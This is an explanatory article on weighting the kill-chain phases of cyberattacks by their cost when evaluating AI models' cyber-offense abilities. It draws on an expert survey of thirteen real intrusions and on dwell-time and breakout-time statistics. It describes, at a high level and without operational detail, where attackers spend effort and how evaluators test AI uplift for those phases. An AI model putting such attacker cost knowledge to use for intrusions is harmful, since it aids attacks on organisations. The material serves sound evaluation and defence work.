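# Using cost data from real intrusions to weight the phases of a cyberattack

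## What does weighting a phase by its cost mean?

Weighting the phases of a cyberattack by cost means that tests of what an AI model can do for an attacker focus on the phases that demand the most time, skill and money. These demands vary widely across an attack on an organisation, which usually runs through several phases, from choosing a victim to stealing or destroying something. A model that takes over months of expert work may change who is able to attack, while one that takes over an afternoon's work changes little. Evaluators, the people in AI companies and government institutes who test models for dangerous abilities, can use evidence from real intrusions to estimate the cost of each phase, test AI on the most costly phases first, and give those results more weight.

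### The phases of an intrusion

The phases usually come from the kill chain, a model that Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020) developed at the American defence company Lockheed Martin and described in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. (The paper dates from about 2011; 2020 is the date of the copy now online.) They borrowed the term from military targeting, where a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. One of their examples is an attack that Lockheed Martin's incident team caught on 3 March 2009.

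| Phase | What the attacker does | The attack of March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Chose five recipients and copied a harmless form from an aerospace institute's website |
| Weaponization | Prepares the exploit and malware for delivery | Hid an exploit and a backdoor in a PDF together with the form |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the target | Sent it by e-mail under the name of a real employee of the institute |
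| Exploitation | Triggers the malicious code | Relied on a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had announced but not yet patched |
| Installation | Puts a backdoor on the machine to keep access | Set the file up to install the backdoor once a recipient opened it |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for steering the machine from outside | Programmed the backdoor to contact an outside server |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys something, or moves on to other machines | Never got this far |

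Twenty days later, the attackers sent another e-mail in the same campaign, this time with a zero-day, an exploit for a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders knew about. But they reused the old installer and backdoor, and the defenders recognised enough of the repeated parts to stop that attempt too. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers must reuse tools to keep intrusions affordable, so a defender who forces them to change every phase makes intrusions more expensive. They left modelling the attacker's costs and benefits to later research.

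The American non-profit MITRE maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. MITRE's *Get Started* describes it as a knowledge base that sorts observed attacker behaviour into tactics (why an attacker does something) and techniques (how). The part that covers ordinary company networks had 15 tactics and 227 techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

The cost of each phase depends heavily on where it starts and ends. Hutchins and colleagues define weaponization narrowly, as joining an exploit to a piece of malware, typically with an automated tool. Under that definition, it could be among the cheapest phases, but finding the vulnerability and writing the exploit would not belong to any phase. Adding up the cost of a whole attack therefore requires a broader definition, in which weaponization covers all the preparation of the exploit and malware.

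### From cost to weight

Haga, Meland and Sindre (2020), in *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, estimate the cost of an attack by listing the resources the attacker needs in each phase, giving each resource a price range, and adding up the phases. Their example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart display. Delivery is expensive there because the display has no connection to outside networks, so the attacker must board the ship or bribe someone who can. In the e-mail attack of 2009, delivery presumably cost very little. The cost of a phase therefore depends on the attack and the target.

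The cost share of a phase is the phase's cost divided by the total cost of the attack. Take an invented attack with just three phases, and measure cost in human-days, meaning days of work by one person of a stated skill level:

| Phase | Cost of one try (human-days) | Cost share | Done afresh in, of 100 completed attacks | Chance that one try succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 70 | 70% | 20 | 90% |
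| Delivery | 5 | 5% | 100 | 20% |
| Actions on objectives | 25 | 25% | 100 | 80% |

A bottleneck is a phase that puts a major hurdle in the attacker's way. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) defines it in its expert survey as a phase that takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. Here, weaponization and actions on objectives meet that threshold, but delivery does not. The threshold is low, since an attack that spread its cost evenly over all seven phases of the kill chain would spend about 14% on each, and all seven would be bottlenecks.

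A phase weight is a number that sets how much the phase counts when an evaluator chooses tests or combines their results. The simplest cost-based weight is the phase's share of the total cost, so weaponization gets 0.70, delivery 0.05 and actions on objectives 0.25. Using the share preserves the difference between a phase at 11% and a phase at 70%, which the bottleneck label does not record.

### Costly, common and likely to fail

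The last two columns of the table describe different properties from cost, and it is easy to slip from one to another.

A phase's weight depends first on how often attackers have to do the work it involves. In the invented example, only 20 attackers in 100 build their own weapon, and the other 80 reuse or buy one for almost nothing. Across all 100 attacks, weaponization then takes 1,400 human-days, delivery 500 and actions on objectives 2,500. Weaponization is therefore 32% of the total, although it is 70% of the human-days in a single custom-built attack. Both figures are correct, but the 70% applies to an attacker who must build everything and the 32% to all attackers together, so an evaluator has to know which of the two a set of weights describes.

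The costs of the phases add up, but their chances of success multiply, because the attacker has to get through every phase. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance of completing an attack as the product of the chances for each phase, given that all earlier phases succeeded. For the example, that gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 14.4%. If an AI model doubled the success rate of delivery from 20% to 40%, the whole attack's chance of success would double to 28.8%, whereas perfect weaponization would raise it only to 16%. But halving the cost of weaponization saves 35 days out of 100, while halving the cost of delivery saves only 2.5.

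A phase can cost a great deal and still rarely fail. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted attacks out of ATT&CK tactics. They sometimes set the success rate of reconnaissance and of resource development (the tactic nearest to weaponization) at 100%, reasoning that an attack that never got through its preparations never started. Their models account for the difficulty of preparing by lowering the number of attempts per attacker per year. Phase weights based on success rates alone would then be zero for these two phases. The word "bottleneck" can add to the confusion, because Murray and colleagues use it for steps that often fail, while Rodriguez and colleagues use it for steps that consume resources.

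A phase's chance of failure does affect its cost when the attacker can try again. If each try at delivery takes five days and works one time in five, the attacker should expect to spend 25 days before one gets through. If the same correction is applied to all three phases, and the attacker can repeat a failed phase by itself at the same cost, delivery's cost share rises from 5% to about 19%, well past the bottleneck line. An estimate based only on the try that worked leaves out the cost of the failed ones. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) instead treats the chance of success as a function of what the attacker spends, and argues that attackers care about how much each extra unit of cost raises that chance.

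### The cost-collapse argument

The main published case for putting cost ahead of the other two is what Rodriguez and colleagues call the cost-collapse argument. Advanced attacks have always taken a lot of time, expertise, tools and infrastructure. Stages such as vulnerability research, exploit development and skilled deception of employees therefore limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Finding a zero-day, for instance, can take an expert months. If AI automates parts of that work, more people can carry out complex attacks. On this view, the primary cyber risk of frontier AI is that it lowers the cost of historically expensive stages.

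Two other papers make similar arguments. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expects cheaper attacks to bring in more attackers and each attacker to launch more attacks. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) presents attacks that language models could already carry out, but probably not yet profitably. It concludes that the open question was whether profit exceeds cost, rather than whether the models were capable. It also notes that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years, while human labour gets no cheaper.

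The argument assumes that cost is what holds attackers back, which is only partly true. Murray and colleagues split risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Lower cost most directly affects the first two. In their nine models, all four factors contributed to the added risk from AI, and none accounted for most of it. These results come from expert judgement and from language models standing in for experts, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, they are a reason to treat cost weights as measuring one large part of the risk and to keep success rates in a separate column.

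### A basket of attacks

To track falling costs, Rodriguez and colleagues propose a "basket of cyber goods", an idea borrowed from the measurement of inflation. A statistical office fixes a basket of things that households buy and weights each price change by the share of spending that goes on it, so a rise in rents moves the index far more than the same percentage rise in the price of salt. In the cyber version, the basket holds typical attacks, and the evaluator tracks how far AI lowers the cost of each stage. With cost shares as weights, the index for the invented attack above falls from 100 to 65 when AI halves the cost of weaponization, and to 97.5 when AI halves the cost of delivery. These values equal the attack's new total cost in human-days, which is the best reason to use cost shares when measuring how much cheaper an attack has become.

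The comparison also shows where frequency belongs. Household spending on a good is its price times the quantity bought, and what attackers spend on a phase is its cost times the number of attacks that include it. Prevalence should therefore determine how much each type of attack counts in the basket, and cost should determine how much each phase counts within an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues argue from cost, but they base the relative weights of specific techniques on prevalence in the wild.

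Attackers don't behave quite like shoppers either. An attacker who cannot complete one phase gets nothing, whereas a household that cannot afford one item can still buy the rest. Attackers also switch methods when relative costs change, which is why the proposed basket changes over time.

### Weights on a limited budget

Rodriguez and colleagues worked with seven types of attack and seven phases, which makes 49 combinations, but they had only 50 test challenges. Covering every combination at all four of their difficulty levels would have taken 196, so they chose challenges that targeted the bottlenecks. Results from the bottlenecks help defenders decide where to spend, as Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) explain in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, their summary for a general audience. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, still list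 frameworks that connect AI capabilities to real security outcomes among the foundations the field has to build.

A plain average also has weights, set by the mix of tests, so reporting one does not avoid the argument about weights. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, or 22%. Its success rate was 40% for operational security (staying hidden), 6.25% for vulnerability exploitation, 30% for malware development and 11.11% for information gathering. If each challenge belongs to one group, these percentages fit the total only when the groups hold 15, 16, 10 and 9 challenges respectively. The weights in the 22% are therefore 30%, 32%, 20% and 18%. They reflect which challenges the team sourced, and nothing suggests that they match what the skills cost an attacker.

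Other weights would have produced a different overall score from the same test runs. The score drops to about 15% if vulnerability exploitation gets 60% of the weight and the other phases share the rest equally, and it rises to about 30% if operational security gets the 60% instead. The score also implicitly weights difficulty, since 28 of the 50 challenges were of medium difficulty and only 12 were hard. A phase with no test has a weight of zero, and Flynn and colleagues found that existing evaluations often leave out evasion and persistence.

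Averaging by category instead of by test still applies hidden weights, which then depend on how the categories are divided. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic Defense Evasion in two (*Updates*, 2026), which raised the number of tactics from 14 to 15. If an evaluator averaged one score per tactic, the split would have raised the weight of evasion from 1/14 (7%) to 2/15 (13%) without any change in attackers' behavior.

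## How have researchers estimated the cost of each phase?

Attackers don't publish what they spend, so researchers estimate what someone would need to carry out an attack. In the Resource Cost Model, they list everything the attacker must obtain and put a price on each item. Google DeepMind instead asked security experts how much work it would take to repeat known attacks. The survey produced estimates of each phase's share of the cost of real intrusions, but one of the thirteen attacks has a very large effect on the results.

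### The Resource Cost Model

Haga, Meland and Sindre built a model for new technology, where few past attacks are on record. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* combines the kill chain with attack trees, which are diagrams of the different ways to reach an attacker's goal. The security researcher Bruce Schneier described attack trees in 1999. The trees in this model break an attack into resources instead of the actions Schneier used.

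Each of the seven phases has its own small tree. The phase is at the top, and below it are the resources it requires, joined by an AND because the attacker needs all of them. Below each resource are the alternative ways to get it, joined by an OR because one is enough. A resource can be a skill, a physical object, a piece of software or a criminal service, a small item such as a password, or an action such as bribing someone.

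In the attack on a ship's electronic chart display, reconnaissance requires four resources:

| Resource (the attacker needs all four) | Alternatives (one is enough) |
|---|---|
| Documentation of the display | Buy it from the maker, or steal it |
| A working display to study | Buy one from the maker or on the black market, or run a software version |
| A list of the equipment on the ship | Bribe an insider |
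| Knowledge of the display's vulnerabilities | Scan and test the display |

Haga and colleagues give every alternative a cost interval and a confidence value between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means there is little evidence for the interval, and a value of 1 means the evidence is exhaustive and the price hardly varies. They put a hardware display at $10,000 to $30,000 and describe the software version as relatively cheap. Their example is loosely based on an attack that other researchers demonstrated together with the Royal Norwegian Navy. That demonstration included no cost figures, so the prices are the team's own estimates.

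To get the cost of the whole attack, let αⱼ be the lowest estimate for the cheapest alternative for resource j, and βⱼ the highest estimate for the most expensive one. Then:

Minimum cost = Σ αⱼ, summed over all resources in all phases

Maximum cost = Σ βⱼ, summed over all resources in all phases

Suppose the software version of the display costs $1,000 to $3,000 (an invented figure). The attacker could then pay anywhere from $1,000 to $30,000 for a display, a factor of thirty, although the price of each alternative varies only by a factor of three. For this reason, Haga and colleagues don't assume that a wide interval means a bad estimate. It can also mean that the attack can be carried out in cheap or expensive ways, and the expensive ones may be harder to detect.

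Wide intervals make phase weights hard to set, though. In another invented attack, reconnaissance costs $5,000 to $40,000, delivery $10,000 to $60,000, and all other phases together $5,000 to $10,000. Reconnaissance could then be as little as 7% of the total, if it is cheap and everything else is expensive, or as much as 73%, if the reverse is true. An evaluator would first have to decide which version of the attack the weights should describe.

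The formula can also count a cost twice, because it adds up the phases separately. In the ship example, most of the width of the cost range comes from the choice between a hardware display and something cheaper, which arises in both reconnaissance and delivery. If the attacker buys one display and uses it in both phases, the modeller has to remember to remove its cost from one of them.

### Why confidence falls as resources are added

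The model calculates the confidence of the total in two steps. For each resource, it averages the confidence values c of the n alternatives, and then it multiplies these averages across all m resources in the attack:

φⱼ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

C = φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φₘ

No φ can be greater than 1, so each additional resource lowers C or leaves it unchanged. Fourteen resources with a confidence of 0.9 each give a total confidence of 0.23, and twenty-eight give 0.05. The ship example also had a very low value. Haga and colleagues consider this natural because an attack that requires many resources is harder to price. They add that the value would have been much higher for one specific make of display, because its costs are more certain.

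Multiplication may not be the right operation here, because the total is a sum of prices, and an overestimate for one resource can offset an underestimate for another. A total built from many rough prices can therefore be more reliable, in percentage terms, than most of the prices in it. Multiplication would be right if each value were the probability that an estimate is correct, the estimates were independent, and a single wrong estimate made the total useless.

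The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the attack. Splitting a resource with a confidence of 0.9 into two resources with 0.9 each lowers its contribution to 0.81, even though analysts know as much as before. Adding an alternative with poor evidence also lowers the average, even if no attacker would choose it. According to Haga and colleagues, the main benefit of the confidence value is that it lets analysts compare attacks. That comparison only makes sense if the trees are about equally detailed.

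### What the model is good for

The team turned the model into a web application that also suggests who might carry out an attack. At first they tried to match the total cost to the attacker's assumed wealth, but this wasn't very useful because the wealthiest attacker isn't always the most likely. The application now also rules out types of attacker who lack the time, technical skill, access or willingness to break the law. For the ship, the most probable attacker was a state-sponsored "cyberwarrior".

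Eight security professionals tried an early version. Seven said the main difficulty was telling a resource from an alternative, and all eight thought that seeing the required resources laid out would make people more aware of the threat. The trials tested whether people could use the tool and found it helpful, but not whether its totals are right, which would be hard to check for technology that few people have attacked.

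The model is meant to help defenders. Haga's master's thesis, also called *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, assumes that an attacker who lacks a single required resource cannot complete the attack. A defender may therefore gain more from blocking a cheap resource than from raising the cost of an expensive one. Some of the eight testers objected that defenders can't block many of these resources.

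Haga and colleagues recommend the model for specific attacks with few resources and few alternatives. For an attack with many possible routes, an analyst would have to build and compare several models, which the researchers admit quickly becomes tedious. They also partly agree with the criticism that the kill chain focuses too much on malware and on breaking in from outside. Other sets of phases might suit social engineering or denial-of-service attacks better.

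### How Google DeepMind surveyed its experts

Rodriguez and colleagues borrowed the division into phases and the use of cost intervals from the Resource Cost Model. But they applied them to real attacks, and they asked experts how much work the attacks took instead of listing resources.

The researchers began with data from Mandiant, a Google company that helps organisations recover from breaches. They used its timelines and detailed breakdowns of real attacks to list likely bottlenecks for different types of attack. For phishing, the list includes gathering information about the target, creating the malicious payload and delivering it. For zero-day attacks, it includes finding the vulnerability, developing a reliable exploit and keeping the vulnerability secret. The list has no numbers, and some of its entries don't fit any one phase of the kill chain. Keeping a vulnerability secret, for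 example, matters from the day the attacker finds it until the last time they use it.

The survey was meant to validate this list. The team selected thirteen attacks from 2010 or later that caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. (Selecting for high impact biases the sample towards unusual attacks.)

| Group | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Stuxnet (2010), Ukraine's power grid (2015) |
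| Destructive attacks and ransomware | WannaCry (2017), NotPetya (2017), Ireland's health service (2021) |
| State espionage | Duqu 2.0 (2015), US Office of Personnel Management (2015), SolarWinds (2020), Storm-0558's intrusion at Microsoft (2023) |
| Major data breaches | Target (2013), Anthem (2015), Equifax (2017), Marriott (2018) |

Ten offensive security experts from Google then estimated what it would take to replicate these attacks. Each expert assessed two attacks, using a detailed description of what the attackers did and achieved in every phase. The experts had to assume that a security expert of median skill at Google would do the work without AI tools. The real attackers differed greatly in skill, so assuming the same worker throughout makes the estimates easier to compare.

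For each phase, the experts estimated the human-days of work and the direct expenses, such as hardware and infrastructure. They gave each estimate as an interval and rated their confidence in it as low, medium or high. They also estimated the minimum that a sophisticated adversary might need, because other attackers might not repeat the original attackers' mistakes.

Ten experts each reviewed two attacks. Seven attacks had two reviewers and six had one. In a consensus round, experts who had reviewed the same attack read each other's estimates and reasoning, and could revise their own. For the other six, a second expert gave anonymous feedback on the first expert's assessment.

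Finally, the team converted the human-days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and calculated each phase's percentage of the attack's total cost. If all the costs are labour, a salary of $250,000 would halve every dollar figure but leave the percentages unchanged.

Rodriguez and colleagues don't explain how they turned intervals into single numbers, or whether the totals include the direct expenses. They write that they converted the "initial" human-day estimates, so the results may not include the revisions from the consensus round.

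### What the survey found

The table gives the published averages for all seven phases. The last column converts the dollars back into approximate human-days, assuming that a year has 250 working days and a human-day therefore costs $2,000. This conversion is an inference and does not come from the survey.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average cost share | Average cost | Approximate human-days |
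|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 | 103 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 | 22 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 | 263 |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | not given | 11.00% | $16,500 | 8 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 | 10 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 | 8 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 | 9 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 | 4 |

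Weaponization was the most frequent bottleneck and had the highest average share, with reconnaissance second on both measures. Major data breaches fit this pattern less well because their bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases. Across the thirteen attacks, phases reached the 10% threshold 34 times, so a typical attack had two or three bottlenecks.

The figure of about 100 days for weaponization suggests that the experts used the broad definition, which includes developing the exploit and the malware.

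### Which attacks the averages cover

Rodriguez and colleagues write that weaponization and reconnaissance took the most resources when "averaged across scenarios where they were bottlenecks". If all the figures in the table were calculated this way, weaponization's 35.94% would be an average over nine attacks and installation's 3.20% would be an average over two.

Each phase's average share most plausibly covers all thirteen attacks, and the calculations below assume this. The averages can't all be limited to attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck, because a bottleneck takes at least 10% of the total and four of the seven averages are below that, including exploitation at 9.82%. The seven averages also add up to 100.46%. Since the shares add up to 100% in every attack, their averages should too if they all cover the same attacks. The small excess may come from rounding.

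On that reading, weaponization took about half of all resources in the nine attacks where it was a bottleneck, compared with an average of 36% across all thirteen. The thirteen shares add up to about 467 percentage points (13 × 35.94). In the four attacks where weaponization wasn't a bottleneck, it took less than 10% each, or less than 40 points in total. That leaves 427 to 467 points for the other nine, an average of 47% to 52%. The same calculation for reconnaissance gives 27% to 36%.

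The number of bottleneck cases also shows whether a phase's median share is at least 10%. With thirteen attacks, the median is the seventh-highest share. Weaponization reached 10% in nine attacks and reconnaissance in seven, so the median share of both is at least 10%. Actions on objectives reached it in only five, so its median share is below 10%, even though its average is 17.60%. The median is useful for this sample because the extreme outlier barely affects it.

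### How SolarWinds changes the result

The outlier is SolarWinds, an espionage campaign that reached its victims through a software company's updates. The survey gives the average for actions on objectives with and without it, which is enough to work out the estimate for this one attack:

Thirteen attacks: 13 × $525,000 = $6,825,000

The twelve others: 12 × $16,500 = $198,000

SolarWinds alone: $6,825,000 − $198,000 = $6,627,000

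By the experts' estimate, the last phase of SolarWinds therefore cost about $6.6 million, or about 13 years of work for one person at $500,000 a year. By the same subtraction with the shares (13 × 17.60 minus 12 × 11.00), this phase made up about 97% of the attack's cost, so all the earlier phases together would have cost about $0.2 million. These figures are inferred from rounded averages and assume that the averages cover all thirteen attacks. If they covered only the five attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck, the last phase of SolarWinds would have cost about $2.6 million.

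With an outlier this large, the method of averaging matters a great deal. The survey's percentages are averages of the shares within each attack. One could also average the dollars first and then calculate the shares. In the next table, the first column of numbers gives the published averages, and the other two are calculated from the published dollar figures.

| Phase | Average of the shares | Share of the average dollars | Share of the average dollars, without SolarWinds in the last phase |
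|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| Weaponization | 36% | 25% | 63% |
| Delivery | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Exploitation | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Installation | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Command and control | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 63% | 5% |

When the dollar amounts are averaged, actions on objectives is the most expensive phase, with 63% of the cost. Without SolarWinds, its share drops to 5% and weaponization's rises to 63%. An evaluator who used these figures as phase weights would test very different skills depending on whether the sample included that one attack.

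The last column is approximate because it excludes SolarWinds only from actions on objectives, the one phase for which the survey gives a figure without it. Excluding SolarWinds from the other six phases as well would hardly change the 5%, since those phases of the attack cost only about $0.2 million together. Weaponization's share would be between 60% and 68%, depending on how that $0.2 million was divided among the six phases.

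The two methods differ in how much each attack counts. Let s be the share of a phase in one attack and K the attack's total cost. Then:

Average of the shares = Σ s / 13

Share of the average dollars = Σ (K × s) / Σ K

The first formula gives each of the thirteen attacks equal weight, about 8%. The second weights each attack by its cost. The attacks cost about $10.9 million in total, of which SolarWinds accounts for about $6.8 million. SolarWinds therefore gets 63% of the weight in the second formula, and its 97% share for the last phase outweighs the shares from the other twelve attacks.

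Averaging the shares limits the effect of SolarWinds but doesn't remove it. Including it raises the average share for actions on objectives from 11.0% to 17.6%. That increase of 6.6 percentage points is close to the maximum for a single attack, 6.8 points, which would come from an attack that used all its resources in that phase.

### Which average to use

If AI halved the cost of actions on objectives in all thirteen attacks, their total cost would fall by 31% (half of 63%), and nearly all of the saving would come from SolarWinds. The cost of each attack would fall by only about 9% on average (half of 17.6%). Dollars are therefore the better measure of how much cheaper a fixed set of attacks has become, while shares are better for identifying where attackers typically face the biggest hurdles.

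The average of the shares is the better starting point for choosing tests, because the tests are meant to cover many kinds of attack, not mainly the most expensive one. The figure without SolarWinds should appear alongside it. Neither average reflects how common each type of attack is.

Simply dropping SolarWinds would be a mistake, however, because long and costly espionage operations do happen, and AI that made them much cheaper could matter a lot. But the sample contains only one such attack, so nobody can tell from it whether they make up one in thirteen attacks or one in a thousand. It would be better to give these operations their own set of weights, which would require several more cases of the same kind. Having the costs for each of the thirteen attacks would also help, since readers could then calculate medians or leave out any case.

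### How reliable the estimates are

Even without the outlier, the survey rests on a small number of judgements. Each attack had one or two reviewers, all from the same company. The experts gave intervals and confidence ratings, but the survey published only averages without ranges, so readers can't tell whether a difference like that between exploitation (9.82%) and delivery (8.30%) is meaningful. Weaponization's lead is large enough that it probably is meaningful, at least for attacks like these.

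The experts also weren't asked how much the attackers had spent. They knew from the descriptions what had worked, so their estimates may leave out much of the time the attackers spent on failed attempts, which would make the estimates too low. But a Google employee starting from nothing would have to build tools that an established group already owns, which would make the estimates too high, especially for weaponization. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

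A replication by another group would help with some of this, but there doesn't seem to be one yet. The closest later work is by Murray and colleagues, who started from Rodriguez and colleagues' list of attack types. They found that the list does not describe whole attacks (phishing, for example, is only one step), and worked with cybersecurity experts to define complete scenarios. For one scenario, nine experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between, but none of these estimates was for the cost of a phase.

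Their results are still relevant to how far a cost survey can be trusted. The experts' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities, which can only lie between 0 and 1. Costs in human-days or dollars also have no upper limit, so a larger panel might disagree widely about them, and two reviewers are too few to show whether it would. The experts also differed a lot in how confident they were in judging their own uncertainty, so one expert's "high confidence" may not mean the same as another's.

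Other methods don't estimate costs in dollars or days. *Graph of Effort* (2025) scores each of the first four phases of the kill chain by the effort an attacker needs to use AI in it. The score is 0 if the attacker can use a ready-made AI tool, and it rises if they first have to train a model or even collect the data for one. Such a score is easier to assign than a price, but it only ranks the phases. A score of 2 doesn't mean twice the cost of a score of 1, so an evaluator can't calculate cost shares from it. In *Assessing cyber threats for storyless systems*, Meland, Sindre and others estimate the likelihood of threats to "storyless" systems, which have little or no history of incidents. They consider the available attackers, their opportunities, their motivation and the means that the attack requires, so the attacker's resources are just one factor among several.

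Phase-by-phase estimates in general are also worth checking, because another method can give a very different result. Anterola and colleagues estimated in two ways the chance that an attacker completes a takeover of an organisation's network. Multiplying the success rates of the individual phases gave 8.4%, while test results for AI at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, suggested 60%, about seven times as high. The phase values come from an earlier paper, which may explain part of the gap.

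Phase costs may be less vulnerable to this problem because errors grow more slowly in a sum than in a product. Researchers could test this by adding one question to a cost survey, asking experts to estimate the human-days for the whole attack before they estimate the separate phases. The researchers could then compare that number with the sum of the phase estimates.

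## What do dwell time and breakout time measure?

Dwell time is the time between a compromise and its detection. Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second one. Security companies measure both every year. Although these figures come from real intrusions rather than the judgements of ten experts, they can't give the cost share of any phase, because they measure elapsed time instead of work and start only once the attacker is inside. They can show that some steps after that point take the intruder very little work.

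### Where each clock starts and stops

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines breakout time as the period between initial access and lateral movement onto another system. In the kill chain, initial access usually happens during exploitation, and lateral movement is part of the last phase, actions on objectives. Breakout time therefore covers the installation and command-and-control phases and ends early in the last phase. Dwell time also starts at initial access, but it ends when defenders detect the intrusion, which can happen during any phase.

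Companies also publish two related times, which start at the same point:

| Measure | The clock stops when | Kill-chain phases it spans |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Someone detects the intrusion | From exploitation to wherever the attacker has got to |
| Breakout time | The attacker reaches a second system | From exploitation to the start of actions on objectives |
| Hand-off time | A second criminal group has access | From exploitation to installation or command and control |
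| Time to data theft | Data leaves the network | From exploitation to actions on objectives |

None of these times could be measured for the e-mail attack of March 2009, because the attackers never gained access to a machine. They had still done the work of the first three phases.

### Dwell time and hand-off time

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired by foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions that used a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average.

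Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, says in a summary of *M-Trends 2026* that the rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication, especially in evading defences. The report points to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. If that is right, the median could have risen because the sample contained more of the types of attack that last longer, even if no type took longer than before. Espionage groups did double their share of the groups Mandiant observed, from 8% to 16%.

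In many criminal attacks, one group breaks in and hands off to another, which carries out the theft or extortion. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off changed far more, falling from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

According to Mandiant, the group that breaks in used to sell its access on underground markets afterwards, as an initial access broker does. Now it increasingly works with a partner from the start and installs the partner's preferred malware during the initial infection. The two groups still have to find each other and agree on terms, but they do so before the measured time begins, so the 1,300-fold drop in hand-off time doesn't mean that a hand-off takes 1,300 times less work. The 22 seconds also excludes any time the second group waits before using its access.

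### How the defender affects dwell time

A defender who notices intrusions sooner shortens the dwell time, even if the attackers do the same work. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the British security company Sophos, shows the size of this effect across 661 cases. Some came from customers whose networks Sophos already monitored, and others from organisations that called in its incident-response team. The median dwell time was two days in the first group, five in the second and three overall.

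Adding monitored customers to the sample can therefore lower the median on its own. SecurityBrief UK reported that this happened a year earlier, when Sophos' median fell from four days to two because the company had started including these customers.

Sometimes the attacker stops the clock. In 44% of the ransomware cases in Mandiant's sample, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, who have to make contact to demand a ransom. Dwell time in these cases is roughly the time the attackers took to get ready, plus any time they chose to wait. A spy has no reason to announce anything, so the 122 days for espionage mostly show how long the defenders failed to notice. (Intrusions that nobody ever notices have no dwell time and don't appear in the figures.)

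The time of the initial intrusion can also be uncertain. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so after 393 days there may be no record of how or when the attacker got in.

### Breakout time and what "65% faster" means

CrowdStrike puts the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. For 2024, CrowdStrike (2025) reported an average of 48 minutes and a fastest time of 51 seconds. The company describes the change in the average as a 65% increase in speed.

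The 65% is an increase in speed, which is the inverse of time. Average breakout time fell from 48 minutes to 29, a drop of 19 minutes, or 40%. Since 48 divided by 29 is about 1.65, attackers were moving at 1.65 times their earlier speed. A 65% drop in time would have made the new average about 17 minutes.

A rival company, ReliaQuest (2026), also reports an average of 48 minutes for 2024, but 34 minutes for 2025. It calls this "29% quicker", meaning 29% less time. The two percentages make the companies' results look further apart than they are:

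| Series | 2024 | 2025 | Reduction in time | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 48 min | 29 min | 40% | 65% |
| ReliaQuest | 48 min | 34 min | 29% | 41% |

The reduction in time is the more useful column for an evaluator who measures cost in human-days, because it is on the same scale as a reduction in cost.

Breakout time can be measured only when the attacker moves to a second system, and some attackers don't need to. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group specialises in online business applications, where one account can give access to many files.

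The averages may also change when a company changes what it counts. CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting report used to cover only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, but the August 2026 edition also includes automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE. If CrowdStrike also included automated attacks in its breakout time, the average would probably fall even if human intruders were no faster.

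### From first access to data theft

Estimates of the time to data theft differ much more than those of breakout time. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) analysed more than 750 incidents and found that attackers took 72 minutes to steal data in the fastest cases. Sivesind (2026) explains in *The Machine-Speed Mandate* that these were the fastest 25% of intrusions, and that the figure was 285 minutes the year before. ReliaQuest's fastest case took six minutes, compared with more than four hours in 2024. But Sophos reports 78.83 hours, or a little over three days, across all types of attack.

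Sophos' figure is about 66 times as long as Palo Alto Networks' 72 minutes. Most of the difference probably arises because Sophos' figure covers all attacks, while Palo Alto Networks' covers only the fastest quarter and so doesn't show how long a typical attacker needs. The two companies' customers may also differ, since 84% of the organisations in Sophos' sample had fewer than 1,000 employees.

Sophos gives enough figures to put together an approximate timeline of an intrusion, hour by hour:

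| Hours after the attack began | Event |
|---|---|
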